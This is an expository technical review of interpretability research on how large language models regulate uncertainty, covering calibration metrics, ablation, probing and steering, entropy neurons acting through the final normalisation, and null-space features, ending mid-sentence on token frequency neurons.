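# Neurons and internal signals that regulate uncertainty in large language models

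## How a language model turns hidden states into probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. A model is more confident when it puts 99% on one continuation than when it spreads its probability over hundreds. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained networks, have found parts of these models that raise or lower this confidence, as well as internal signals they can use to estimate how uncertain a model is. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 0.1 to 27 billion parameters (learned numbers), because the experiments need direct access to a model's internals.

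What uncertainty does inside a language model is much less clear. The model might use it to weight the information it processes, so that doubtful information counts for less in every later step. Predictive processing theories hold that brains work this way and that a signal's weight is its *precision*, the inverse of its variance. Alternatively, uncertainty might affect only the final probabilities, much as a forecaster who has already decided to predict rain might lower the stated chance from 90% to 70%. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing where in the computation a change happens and which later steps can still use the result.

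### From token to probability

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which researchers still use constantly as a test subject, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Models of this type work from left to right. They treat the probability of a passage as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

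$$P(\text{The capital of}) = P(\text{The}) \times P(\text{capital}\mid\text{The}) \times P(\text{of}\mid\text{The capital})$$

A language model repeatedly produces a probability distribution for the next token. This section briefly outlines how a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, processes "is", the last token of the prompt "The capital of France is". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full algebra.

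A learned table supplies a starting vector for "is", 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2. This is the beginning of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Each layer makes two additions. With $h_{\ell-1}$ for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

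where Attn is the attention block and MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, is the feed-forward layer. Nothing overwrites the stream. By the end it equals the starting vector plus the sum of everything the components added along the way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this additive structure as central, because it lets a researcher ask what each component contributed.

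Attention moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each one computes a query vector from the stream at "is" and a key vector from the stream at every position up to and including "is". It then compares them:

$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Each of those positions also has a third vector, the value. The head sums the values, weighted by $a_{i,j}$, and adds the result to the stream at "is". A head with most of its weight on "France" therefore brings over information about France. These weights are the most obvious way a transformer gives some inputs more influence than others.

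The feed-forward layer handles one position at a time. It consists of neurons, and its output is a plain sum over them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w_{\text{out},u}, \qquad n_u = g(x \cdot w_{\text{in},u})$$

The activation value $n_u$ measures how well the current stream matches the pattern that the input vector $w_{\text{in},u}$ detects, after a non-linear function $g$ is applied. The neuron then adds its output vector $w_{\text{out},u}$, multiplied by $n_u$, to the stream. This is the original design without the small constant terms; many recent models use a gated variant. After training, the direction of the output vector is fixed and only $n_u$ varies from token to token, so a neuron's possible effects depend heavily on that direction.

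After the last layer comes the final normalisation. In GPT-2 this is LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

The formula subtracts the mean $m(x)$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation (with a tiny $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero), then multiplies each entry by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, uses RMSNorm instead, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Similar normalisation steps also come before each attention and feed-forward block, though the equations above omit them.

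One can fold the subtraction, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the neighbouring weight matrices, but not the division, because the divisor depends on the vector being normalized (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*). All components share that divisor, so if one neuron adds a very long vector to the stream, everything else shrinks in proportion. Entropy neurons can change a model's confidence this way (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*).

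The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns the normalised stream into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, $z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)$, where $L$ is the last layer. Softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged, since the extra factor cancels. Halving every logit changes them to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the order stays the same but the model is less confident.

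Finally, the software around the model picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw from the distribution. It appends the token to the prompt and runs the model again, but does not pass on the probability of 0.67. If it picks "Paris", the next step starts from the vector for "Paris", which is the same whether the probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

Attention at later positions can use what the middle layers wrote to the residual stream at an earlier token, such as "is", so an uncertainty signal in those layers can affect many later computations. No attention block comes after the last feed-forward layer, so a neuron in that layer can influence the rest of the text only by changing which token is picked.

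### Output entropy

Output entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

For the three cities, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the terms are about 0.27, 0.34 and 0.22, so $H$ is 0.83 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms). Halving the logits raises the entropy to 1.02. Three equal probabilities would give the maximum, $\ln 3$ or about 1.10, and putting all the probability on one token would give zero. With GPT-2's full vocabulary, the maximum is about 10.8.

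High entropy means low confidence. Entropy does not identify the most likely token or show whether that token is correct. A model that assigns "Lyon" a probability of 0.99 has very low entropy even if "Lyon" is wrong.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration is a property of a population of answers and is separate from accuracy. Confidence can be measured from token probabilities or from the model's own words ("I am 80% sure"), and a model may be well calibrated by one measure and poorly calibrated by the other.

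The usual score is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The number depends on how one draws the bins, which papers seldom justify.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

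A model can rank its correct answers above its wrong ones by confidence and still be badly overconfident. Suppose a model answers four questions with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93, and gets the first two right and the last two wrong. Every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. But average confidence is 0.96 and only half the answers are right, so with all four in one bin, ECE is 0.46. A model can also be perfectly calibrated even though its confidence doesn't help identify errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time.

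Real models can also rank their answers well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested five open models on seven tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Qwen3 4B and GLM4 9B ranked their answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.817 and 0.826, but Qwen3's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.149, about four times GLM4's 0.037. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, Gemma 3 12B had a respectable AUROC of 0.814 but an ECE of 0.231.

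Xie and colleagues attribute much of the miscalibration to reinforcement learning, the late stage of training that rewards preferred outputs. Ordinary next-token training pushes probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning instead concentrates probability on whatever earns reward, even where the advantage is slight. When they gave Qwen3 4B a further round of supervised training, its average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and its AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. This fits their account, but it comes from one small model trained on the same kinds of task as the test. The result is also a reason to be careful about applying findings on a base model's confidence to the chat version, since the base model has had only next-token training.

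A component that lowered confidence by the same amount everywhere could correct a model's calibration without improving how it ranks its answers by confidence. Better ranking requires information about which answers are more likely to be wrong, and that information seems to be scarcer. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by declining to answer required discarding 52% of the correct answers.

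### Uncertain about what?

A model can be uncertain about which word comes next, about which meaning is right, or about whether its answer is true. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the difference between wording and meaning with three answers to a question about the capital of France: "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94, and merging the two that mean the same thing lowers it to 0.33. Low entropy over meanings doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, since a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

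Entropy over meanings detects false answers poorly when models have learned common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built from such misconceptions, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers that used the model's hidden states. On more ordinary questions, confidence over meanings can track accuracy well. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated over meanings when they answered in a word or a sentence, without being trained for it. Instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning broke this calibration, as did step-by-step reasoning before answering.

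### Ablation, probing and steering

Three tools supply nearly all the evidence on what happens inside, and they license different conclusions.

**Ablation** replaces a component's activity, usually with its average, to see what changes without it. For neuron $i$ in the last layer, the researcher replaces the final stream $x$ with

$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,w_{\text{out},i}$$

where $\bar n_i$ is the neuron's mean activation over some sample of text. If the output gets worse, the neuron was needed, at least for text of that kind.

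A component may be important even if ablating it changes little, because later components often make up for its absence. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that ablation can therefore understate a component's importance and also misattribute what it did. Some of this self-repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a component can shrink the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this effect accounts for up to around 30% of self-repair on average, and adds that ablation can leave a model in states that no real input would produce. This rescaling is a particular problem for research on confidence, because the same division is one of the mechanisms under study.

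**Probing** tests what information a hidden state holds. A researcher runs a few thousand questions through a model, saves the residual stream at some layer, labels each case (say, by whether the model answered correctly) and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. Good accuracy on new questions shows that the information is present in a form the classifier can use, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that the stream can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the label. For example, a probe trained to predict correctness might instead detect how famous the person in the question is. One safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much better the real one does. Poor accuracy is also weak evidence that the information is missing, since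 it may be present in a form too complex for a simple classifier.

The natural next step is to delete what the probe found. If the probe's direction is $w$, one removes that part of the hidden state $h$ and lets the model carry on:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

If deleting a direction changes the model's behaviour, this is evidence that the model uses the information stored there. A lack of change is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that the information usually does survive in the remaining directions, and that the deletion measures only how much the model depended on one particular format.

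**Steering** adds a chosen vector to the stream during a run, $\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often compute $v$ by averaging the hidden states over each of two contrasting sets of prompts, such as questions the model answers and questions it declines, and subtracting one average from the other. If adding $v$ makes the model decline questions it would otherwise answer, the direction has causal influence. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature was necessary on the inputs tested, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in a given context.

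Steering shows how a direction can affect a model's output, but the direction may not have that effect when the model runs normally. Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use, and that directions found on one task often fail on another. A model that sounds less sure after steering may have processed its input differently, or it may have processed it the same way and flattened the probabilities at the end. To tell these apart, researchers need to measure partway through the network whether changing the uncertainty signal also changes the attention weights and the contributions of later layers.

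## Entropy neurons and the final normalisation step

Researchers have worked out in particular detail how a handful of neurons in the last feed-forward layer regulate confidence. These entropy neurons make the distribution over next tokens flatter or sharper, mostly without changing which token is most likely. They do this indirectly, by changing the length of the residual stream, which changes the number that the final normalisation divides by.

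### Long output vectors with little effect on the logits

Stolfo and colleagues recount that in 2023 Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov found neurons in GPT-2 with unusually long output vectors that hardly changed the logits when added to the residual stream. Katz and Belinkov guessed that these neurons acted as regularisers, adding a constant bias to the stream, but did not connect them with the model's confidence.

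Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found the same neurons independently. Weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights during training, which pulls useless weights towards zero, so a neuron that keeps a long output vector is probably doing something useful. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked at the neurons with the largest weights and manually raised the activation of one of them. This greatly increased the divisor in the final normalisation and raised output entropy, while the ranking of the tokens stayed largely the same.

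They named these neurons entropy neurons and compared their effect to raising the temperature, a number by which the software around a model can divide every logit before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. They also found an "anti-entropy" neuron, which lowers the divisor and the entropy as its activation rises. In a small GPT-2 model, they found a neuron of each kind forming an opposed pair.

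The experiment did not show what the neurons do on ordinary text, or how such a long vector could have so little direct effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues studied both questions in 2024, first in GPT-2 Small and then in six other models with up to 7 billion parameters.

### How a longer vector lowers confidence

Take the residual stream $x$ as it reaches the final normalisation, with its mean already subtracted, and split it into two perpendicular parts, $x = r + s$. The part $s$ lies in the effective null space, the directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. The part $r$ holds everything else. By Pythagoras,

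$$\|x\| = \sqrt{\|r\|^2 + \|s\|^2}$$

The standard deviation of the entries of $x$ is this length divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. If one folds the learned scale $\gamma$ into $W_U$ and ignores $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ for the moment, the logits are

$$z = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{W_U(r+s)}{\|x\|} \;\approx\; \sqrt{d}\;\frac{W_U\,r}{\sqrt{\|r\|^2+\|s\|^2}}$$

The null-space part has dropped out of the numerator but is still in the denominator. An entropy neuron adds a vector that lies almost entirely in the null space, so $r$ stays the same and the length grows from $\|x\|$ to $\|x'\|$. Every logit then shrinks by the same factor:

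$$z' = \frac{z}{T}, \qquad T = \frac{\|x'\|}{\|x\|}$$

This has the same form as the temperature setting, except that the model computes $T$ itself, afresh for every token.

Suppose the final residual stream has length 10, with no null-space part, and gives "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille" the logits 4, 2 and 0. An entropy neuron adds a perpendicular null-space vector of length 17.3. The new length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 17.3^2}$, or about 20, so the normalisation divides by twice as much and the logits become 2, 1 and 0. "Paris" remains the most likely token, but its probability falls from 0.87 to 0.67, while "Lyon" rises from 0.12 to 0.24 and "Marseille" from 0.02 to 0.09. Entropy rises from about 0.44 to 0.83 nats.

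Adding a short vector has very little effect on the logits. A perpendicular vector of length 5 would increase the total length only from 10 to 11.2 and shrink the logits by about a tenth. A vector of length 1 would shrink them by half a percent. A neuron that works this way therefore has to add a long vector, which requires either a long output vector or a large activation.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in real models, the null-space component already makes up a substantial part of the residual stream's length. A neuron can lengthen the stream by adding to this component or shorten it by cancelling some of it. In the example, cancelling the null-space component of length 17.3 would bring the logits back to 4, 2 and 0. The same mechanism therefore allows for anti-entropy neurons as well as entropy neurons.

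LayerNorm, unlike RMSNorm, adds a shift $\beta$ after the division, which contributes the same scores to the logits for every input. A larger divisor therefore shrinks only the part of the logits that depends on the context. As that part shrinks, the fixed scores have relatively more influence, and two tokens with similar logits can swap ranks.

Because all components are divided by the same number, an entropy neuron cannot weaken doubtful evidence without also weakening solid evidence. It acts after the model has combined its evidence, when only the sharpness of the resulting distribution remains to be set.

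### Finding the null space and the neurons that use it

GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. With so many more outputs than inputs, nothing in the arithmetic forces any direction of the residual stream to disappear. Stolfo and colleagues checked whether some do anyway by means of a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the matrix as

$$W_U = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i v_i^{\top}$$

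The $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, and each $a_i$ is a pattern of changes across the vocabulary. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the size of the change in the logits per unit of movement along $v_i$. The singular values are ordered from largest to smallest, and in GPT-2 Small they drop sharply to nearly zero around index 755 of 768. About a dozen directions therefore have almost no direct effect on the output, and the output vectors of the entropy neurons point almost exclusively along them.

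This outcome of training is a little surprising, since each of those directions could have carried information about the next token. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, is partly responsible. Dropout encourages a network to store information redundantly, and redundancy in the unembedding matrix would show up as directions that add nothing new.

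Stolfo and colleagues tested this idea by comparing two versions of Pythia 160M, a small model from a family that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. The versions differed only in whether training used dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values overall, and the gap was widest for the smallest ten or so. This supports the link between dropout and the null space. The link between dropout and entropy neurons is still a hypothesis, because the comparison covered the matrix and not the neurons, and Stolfo and colleagues do not rule out entropy neurons in models trained without dropout.

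They used two measures to pick out the neurons. The first, LogitVar, compares a neuron's output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ with the row $w_t$ of the unembedding matrix that belongs to each token $t$:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}}) = \mathrm{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{w_t \cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\|w_t\|\,\|w_{\text{out}}\|}\right)$$

A neuron that promotes "Paris" and suppresses other words has a high LogitVar. A neuron whose output vector is almost equally similar to every row of the unembedding matrix has a LogitVar near zero. It directly adds nearly the same amount to every logit, and the softmax cancels any constant shift. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues selected six neurons that combined a low LogitVar with a long output vector.

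The second measure, $\rho$, is the fraction of the output vector's length that lies in the null space:

$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^{\top} w_{\text{out}}\|}{\|w_{\text{out}}\|}$$

Here $V_0$ contains the last $k$ singular directions. A neuron with $\rho = 1$ writes only into the null space. With $k = 12$, as in GPT-2 Small, a random vector would score about $\sqrt{12/768}$, or 0.125. For LLaMA2 7B, whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, $k$ is 40. A larger $k$ raises every neuron's score because it counts more directions as part of the null space.

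### Separating the two routes to the output

A neuron in the last layer can affect the output in two ways. Its output vector can change the logits directly, or it can change the divisor. Stolfo and colleagues separated these by running the same ablation twice. First they let the divisor adjust and measured how much the loss changed. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then repeated the ablation with the divisor frozen at its original value:

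$$\mathrm{TE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}(x^{-i})\bigr|, \qquad \mathrm{DE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{frozen}}(x^{-i})\bigr|$$

The total effect, TE, includes both routes, while the direct effect, DE, excludes the one through the divisor. $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ estimates the fraction of the neuron's effect that passes through the normalisation. If ablating the neuron changes the loss by 0.010 on average, and by 0.002 with the divisor frozen, the normalisation accounts for 80% of the effect.

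The experiment in GPT-2 Small compared the six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for the random neurons but a large one for the entropy neurons, whose direct effect was in some cases only a small fraction of the total. Across the whole last layer, the effects of the neurons with the highest $\rho$ depended most on the normalisation.

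In LLaMA2 7B, ablating the neurons that depend on the normalisation changed the output entropy but rarely changed which token the model ranked as most likely. The normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect in LLaMA2 7B, GPT-2 Small and Phi-2 (2.7B parameters), but only 30 to 40% in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and Gemma 2B. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training settings explain this gap, but did not test which ones.

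These percentages are approximate. The test averages absolute changes in loss, so the ratio does not show when the two routes partly cancel on a given token. A large total effect also does not mean that a neuron improves predictions, because the measure counts increases and decreases in loss alike.

The result also showed a limitation of direct logit attribution, which interpretability researchers often use to estimate what a component does. This method multiplies the component's output by the unembedding matrix and treats the normalisation divisor as a constant, which makes entropy neurons appear to have almost no effect. It also gives inaccurate estimates for attention heads. Baroni and colleagues compared the estimates with the heads' true direct effects in GPT-2 Small and found that the average error was 49% of the average effect.

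### Small changes in the logits that still matter

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) shows that content in these directions can directly affect the prediction, even though the name "null space" suggests otherwise. Xu tested ten base models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion. For each model, Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced the final residual stream's content there with its average. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in random directions. Xu kept the divisor fixed throughout, so the changes could affect the prediction only directly.

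The changes along the smallest directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, as expected, but changed the predicted distribution several times more. They also replaced the most likely token in 25 to 48% of documents, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes.

The explanation lies in how one adds up changes across the vocabulary. Write $\delta_t$ for the change in the logit of token $t$, and $V$ for the number of tokens. The overall movement of the logits, $D$, and the approximate change in the prediction, $F$, are then sums over the same pairs of tokens with different weights:

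$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<t'}(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2, \qquad 2F = \sum_{t<t'} p_t\,p_{t'}\,(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2$$

$D$ counts every pair of tokens equally, and nearly all pairs consist of implausible next tokens. $F$ depends almost entirely on the few plausible tokens. Xu's example is a sentence about pouring milk, where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. Suppose each has a probability of one half. If the logit of "cup" rises by 0.1 and that of "glass" falls by 0.1, $D$ is 0.02 and $F$ is 0.005. If two implausible tokens move by these amounts instead, $D$ is still 0.02 but $F$ is close to zero. Xu found that the most likely next tokens differ from each other along the smallest singular directions far more than random pairs of tokens do.

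LogitVar has the same weakness as $D$ because it counts every token equally. A neuron could score close to zero and still affect whether the model predicts "cup" or "glass". The test with the frozen divisor avoids this problem by measuring the change in loss, so Xu's objection does not apply to the estimate of 80% for GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2. In Pythia and Gemma, most of the effect bypasses the normalisation, perhaps partly because of the small direct changes that Xu measured.

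Xu's 5% is also a much larger region than the null space in the original work. In a model with 4,096 entries per vector, it includes about 205 directions, while Stolfo and colleagues used 40 for LLaMA2 7B. Xu replaced everything in that region, including what other components had written there. When Xu let the model recompute the divisor, the excess over random changes grew by at most 21%, so the direct route matters more for the region as a whole, even though individual entropy neurons act mostly through the divisor in some models.

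### Removing the normalisation

If entropy neurons act through the division in the final normalisation step, they should stop working when the divisor is fixed. Baroni and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 by replacing the divisor in each normalisation step with a constant, the average standard deviation at that point in the network. Replacing every divisor at once breaks the model, so they replaced them one at a time, with further training in between, and left the final normalisation step until last. An extra penalty kept the size of the residual stream similar from token to token. They also trained control models for the same number of training steps, with normalisation intact and no penalty.

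The models performed nearly as well without normalisation. On held-out web text, GPT-2 Medium had a loss of 2.764 without it, compared with 2.739 for the control. On a second, filtered collection of text, the loss was 2.635 without normalisation, 2.572 for the control and 2.539 for the original model. Longer training did not close the gap with the controls, so normalisation seems to bring a small but lasting benefit.

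Baroni and colleagues identified the same top three entropy neurons in all three versions of GPT-2 Medium, using a score that divides the length of a neuron's output vector by its LogitVar. In the original model, ablating all three neurons lowered entropy by over 3% while changing the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without normalisation, ablating them changed neither entropy nor loss, even though their output vectors were still long and pointed mostly into the null space.

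Part of this result follows from the algebra, since a vector that the unembedding matrix maps to zero cannot change the logits unless something divides by its length. The experiment adds evidence that the neurons do not affect the output in any other important way, at least in GPT-2 Medium. It also limits how valuable the neurons can be, because a model can lose this mechanism, along with every other use of normalisation, and still predict text nearly as well.

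GPT-2 Medium becomes overconfident without normalisation. Its average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and its expected calibration error rose to 0.034. The paper gives the original model's calibration error as 0.0019, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019, because the confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. If so, the error rose by a factor of about 1.8, rather than the 18 calculated from the printed figure.

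Removing normalisation lowered entropy by about 12%, and the disabled neurons probably explain only part of that drop. Ablating the top three neurons lowered entropy by roughly a quarter as much. The comparison is rough, because ablation keeps each neuron's average contribution and because more than three neurons may be involved. Still, Baroni and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and suggest that attention and feed-forward layers now receive more variable inputs and may handle uncertainty less well as a result. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the control model brought its entropy down to the level of the model without normalisation, but a gap of about 0.06 in the loss remained.

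The additional training is another possible cause. In the control version of GPT-2 Medium, which kept its normalisation, the entropy neurons also lost some of their effect, possibly because its null space became slightly smaller. The fall from 2.86 to 2.53 compares the edited model with the original, not the control, so the additional training may account for part of it.

The results for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, give some reason to worry about this. Its entropy was 2.396 in the original, 2.358 in the control and 2.381 without normalisation, so additional training alone made it more confident than additional training with normalisation removed. Its calibration error was 0.022 in both the original and the control, and 0.025 without normalisation, a much smaller rise than in GPT-2 Medium.

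GPT-2 XL also differs from the smaller models in its response to ablation. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating its top three entropy neurons moved its confidence in the opposite direction, and they offer no explanation. The selection may have picked up anti-entropy neurons, because the score depends on a neuron's LogitVar and the length of its output vector, and neither shows whether the neuron lengthens or shortens the residual stream.

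The edited GPT-2 XL failed badly on a few unusual inputs. Its average loss on one unfiltered collection of text was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, and three passages out of 10,000 accounted for nearly all of the difference. Each contained control characters or combinations of characters that the additional training had not covered. After these characters, the loss on single tokens reached as much as five million, meaning that the model gave almost no probability to the token that came next. The final normalisation step prevents such extremes because it fixes the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding matrix, up to the learned scale, and so caps the size of any logit. This step therefore limits a model's confidence even without entropy neurons.

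The first version of the paper concluded that normalisation "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The version published in 2026, retitled *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that normalisation is not essential for comparable performance after training. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, given the change in calibration and the failures on unusual text.

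Other researchers are trying to do without normalisation for practical reasons. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) describes a method that gradually turns a normalisation step into a linear map, which engineers can merge into the neighbouring weights after training. If they replaced the final normalisation step this way, entropy neurons would lose their route to the output in those models too.

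### Null-space features in Gemma 2

Studies of single neurons can miss a signal that many components produce together. Sun and colleagues looked for such signals with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states by adding up a few directions, called features or latents, from a large dictionary. Each feature is meant to be sparse, or active on only a small share of tokens, but some are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many researchers had suspected that these dense features were a by-product of training the autoencoder.

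Sun and colleagues examined the features in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they measured how much of its input direction lay in the unembedding matrix's last ten singular directions. Only 0.4% of features scored above 0.2. Three quarters of these were dense, and they made up 40% of the layer's dense features.

Sun and colleagues then removed the information along some of these directions and measured the change in output entropy. Several features had a much larger effect than 50 randomly chosen ones. One that stood out belonged to a pair of features pointing in opposite directions, which together describe a position along a single line. That position correlated strongly with the model's output entropy. When they froze the divisor in the final RMSNorm and repeated the ablation, entropy changed much less.

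The finding adds evidence for the mechanism that does not depend on selecting individual neurons. Gemma 2 2B carries a signal in its null space that tracks its output entropy. The ablations show that this signal also influences entropy, and it does so partly through the normalisation.

Other null-space features had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of them relate to attention sinks, in which many attention heads place most of their weight on the first token of a text when no token is relevant. Nicola Cancedda had linked the smallest singular directions to attention sinks in 2024, in experiments on LLaMA 2 models. A component that writes into the null space is therefore not necessarily an entropy neuron, so a high $\rho$ should be backed by a test of what the component does.

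### Entropy neurons with short output vectors

Researchers first searched for entropy neurons by looking for long output vectors, but entropy neurons don't have them in every model. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in five models as part of *Context Copying Modulation*, a study of how models select between what a prompt states and what they learned in training. In GPT-2, the neurons with low LogitVar and high $\rho$ had long output vectors, as expected. In Llama 3 8B, such neurons had shorter vectors than other neurons. Tighidet and colleagues therefore selected neurons by LogitVar and $\rho$ alone. They placed the edge of the null space at the sharp drop in singular values.

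| Model | Entries in the residual stream | Directions in the null space | Last-layer neurons selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 40 | 0.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 48 | 0.11% |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 48 | 0.15% |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 96 | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 96 | 0.07% |

The selection yields 6 to 14 neurons in each model. For GPT-2 Small, the null space here has 40 directions, whereas Stolfo and colleagues used 12 for the same matrix. A random vector would have a $\rho$ of about 0.23 with 40 directions and 0.125 with 12, so values of $\rho$ from the two papers are not comparable.

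In Llama 3 8B these neurons have short output vectors, which removes one of the original reasons for thinking that they matter. Gurnee and colleagues had argued that, because long vectors are penalised, a model would keep one only if it was useful. The mechanism could still work, because a neuron lengthens the residual stream by adding its output vector multiplied by its activation. Llama 3 8B uses gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two numbers and can become large. With an ordinary activation, though, a short vector would barely change the divisor in the normalisation step.

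Applying the frozen-divisor test to these neurons would show which is the case. Tighidet and colleagues instead ablated them and measured changes in context copying, which does not separate the two routes. Llama 3 8B is also among the largest models studied in this line of research, along with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in Xu's study. The evidence that entropy neurons work mainly through the normalisation comes from base models of at most 7 billion parameters, which had not gone through the reinforcement learning that changes a chat model's confidence.

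## Token frequency neurons and the pull towards common words

Entropy neurons flatten or sharpen a distribution without favouring common or rare words. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons in the last layer, which they named token frequency neurons, that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its overall frequency. These neurons push the output towards or away from the *unigram distribution*, in which each token's probability is its share of a large body of text, regardless of context.

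### Why word frequency is a sensible fallback

Suppose a model has no usable information about the context. Write $f_i$ for the frequency of token $i$ and $p_i$ for the probability the model gives it. The average loss is then

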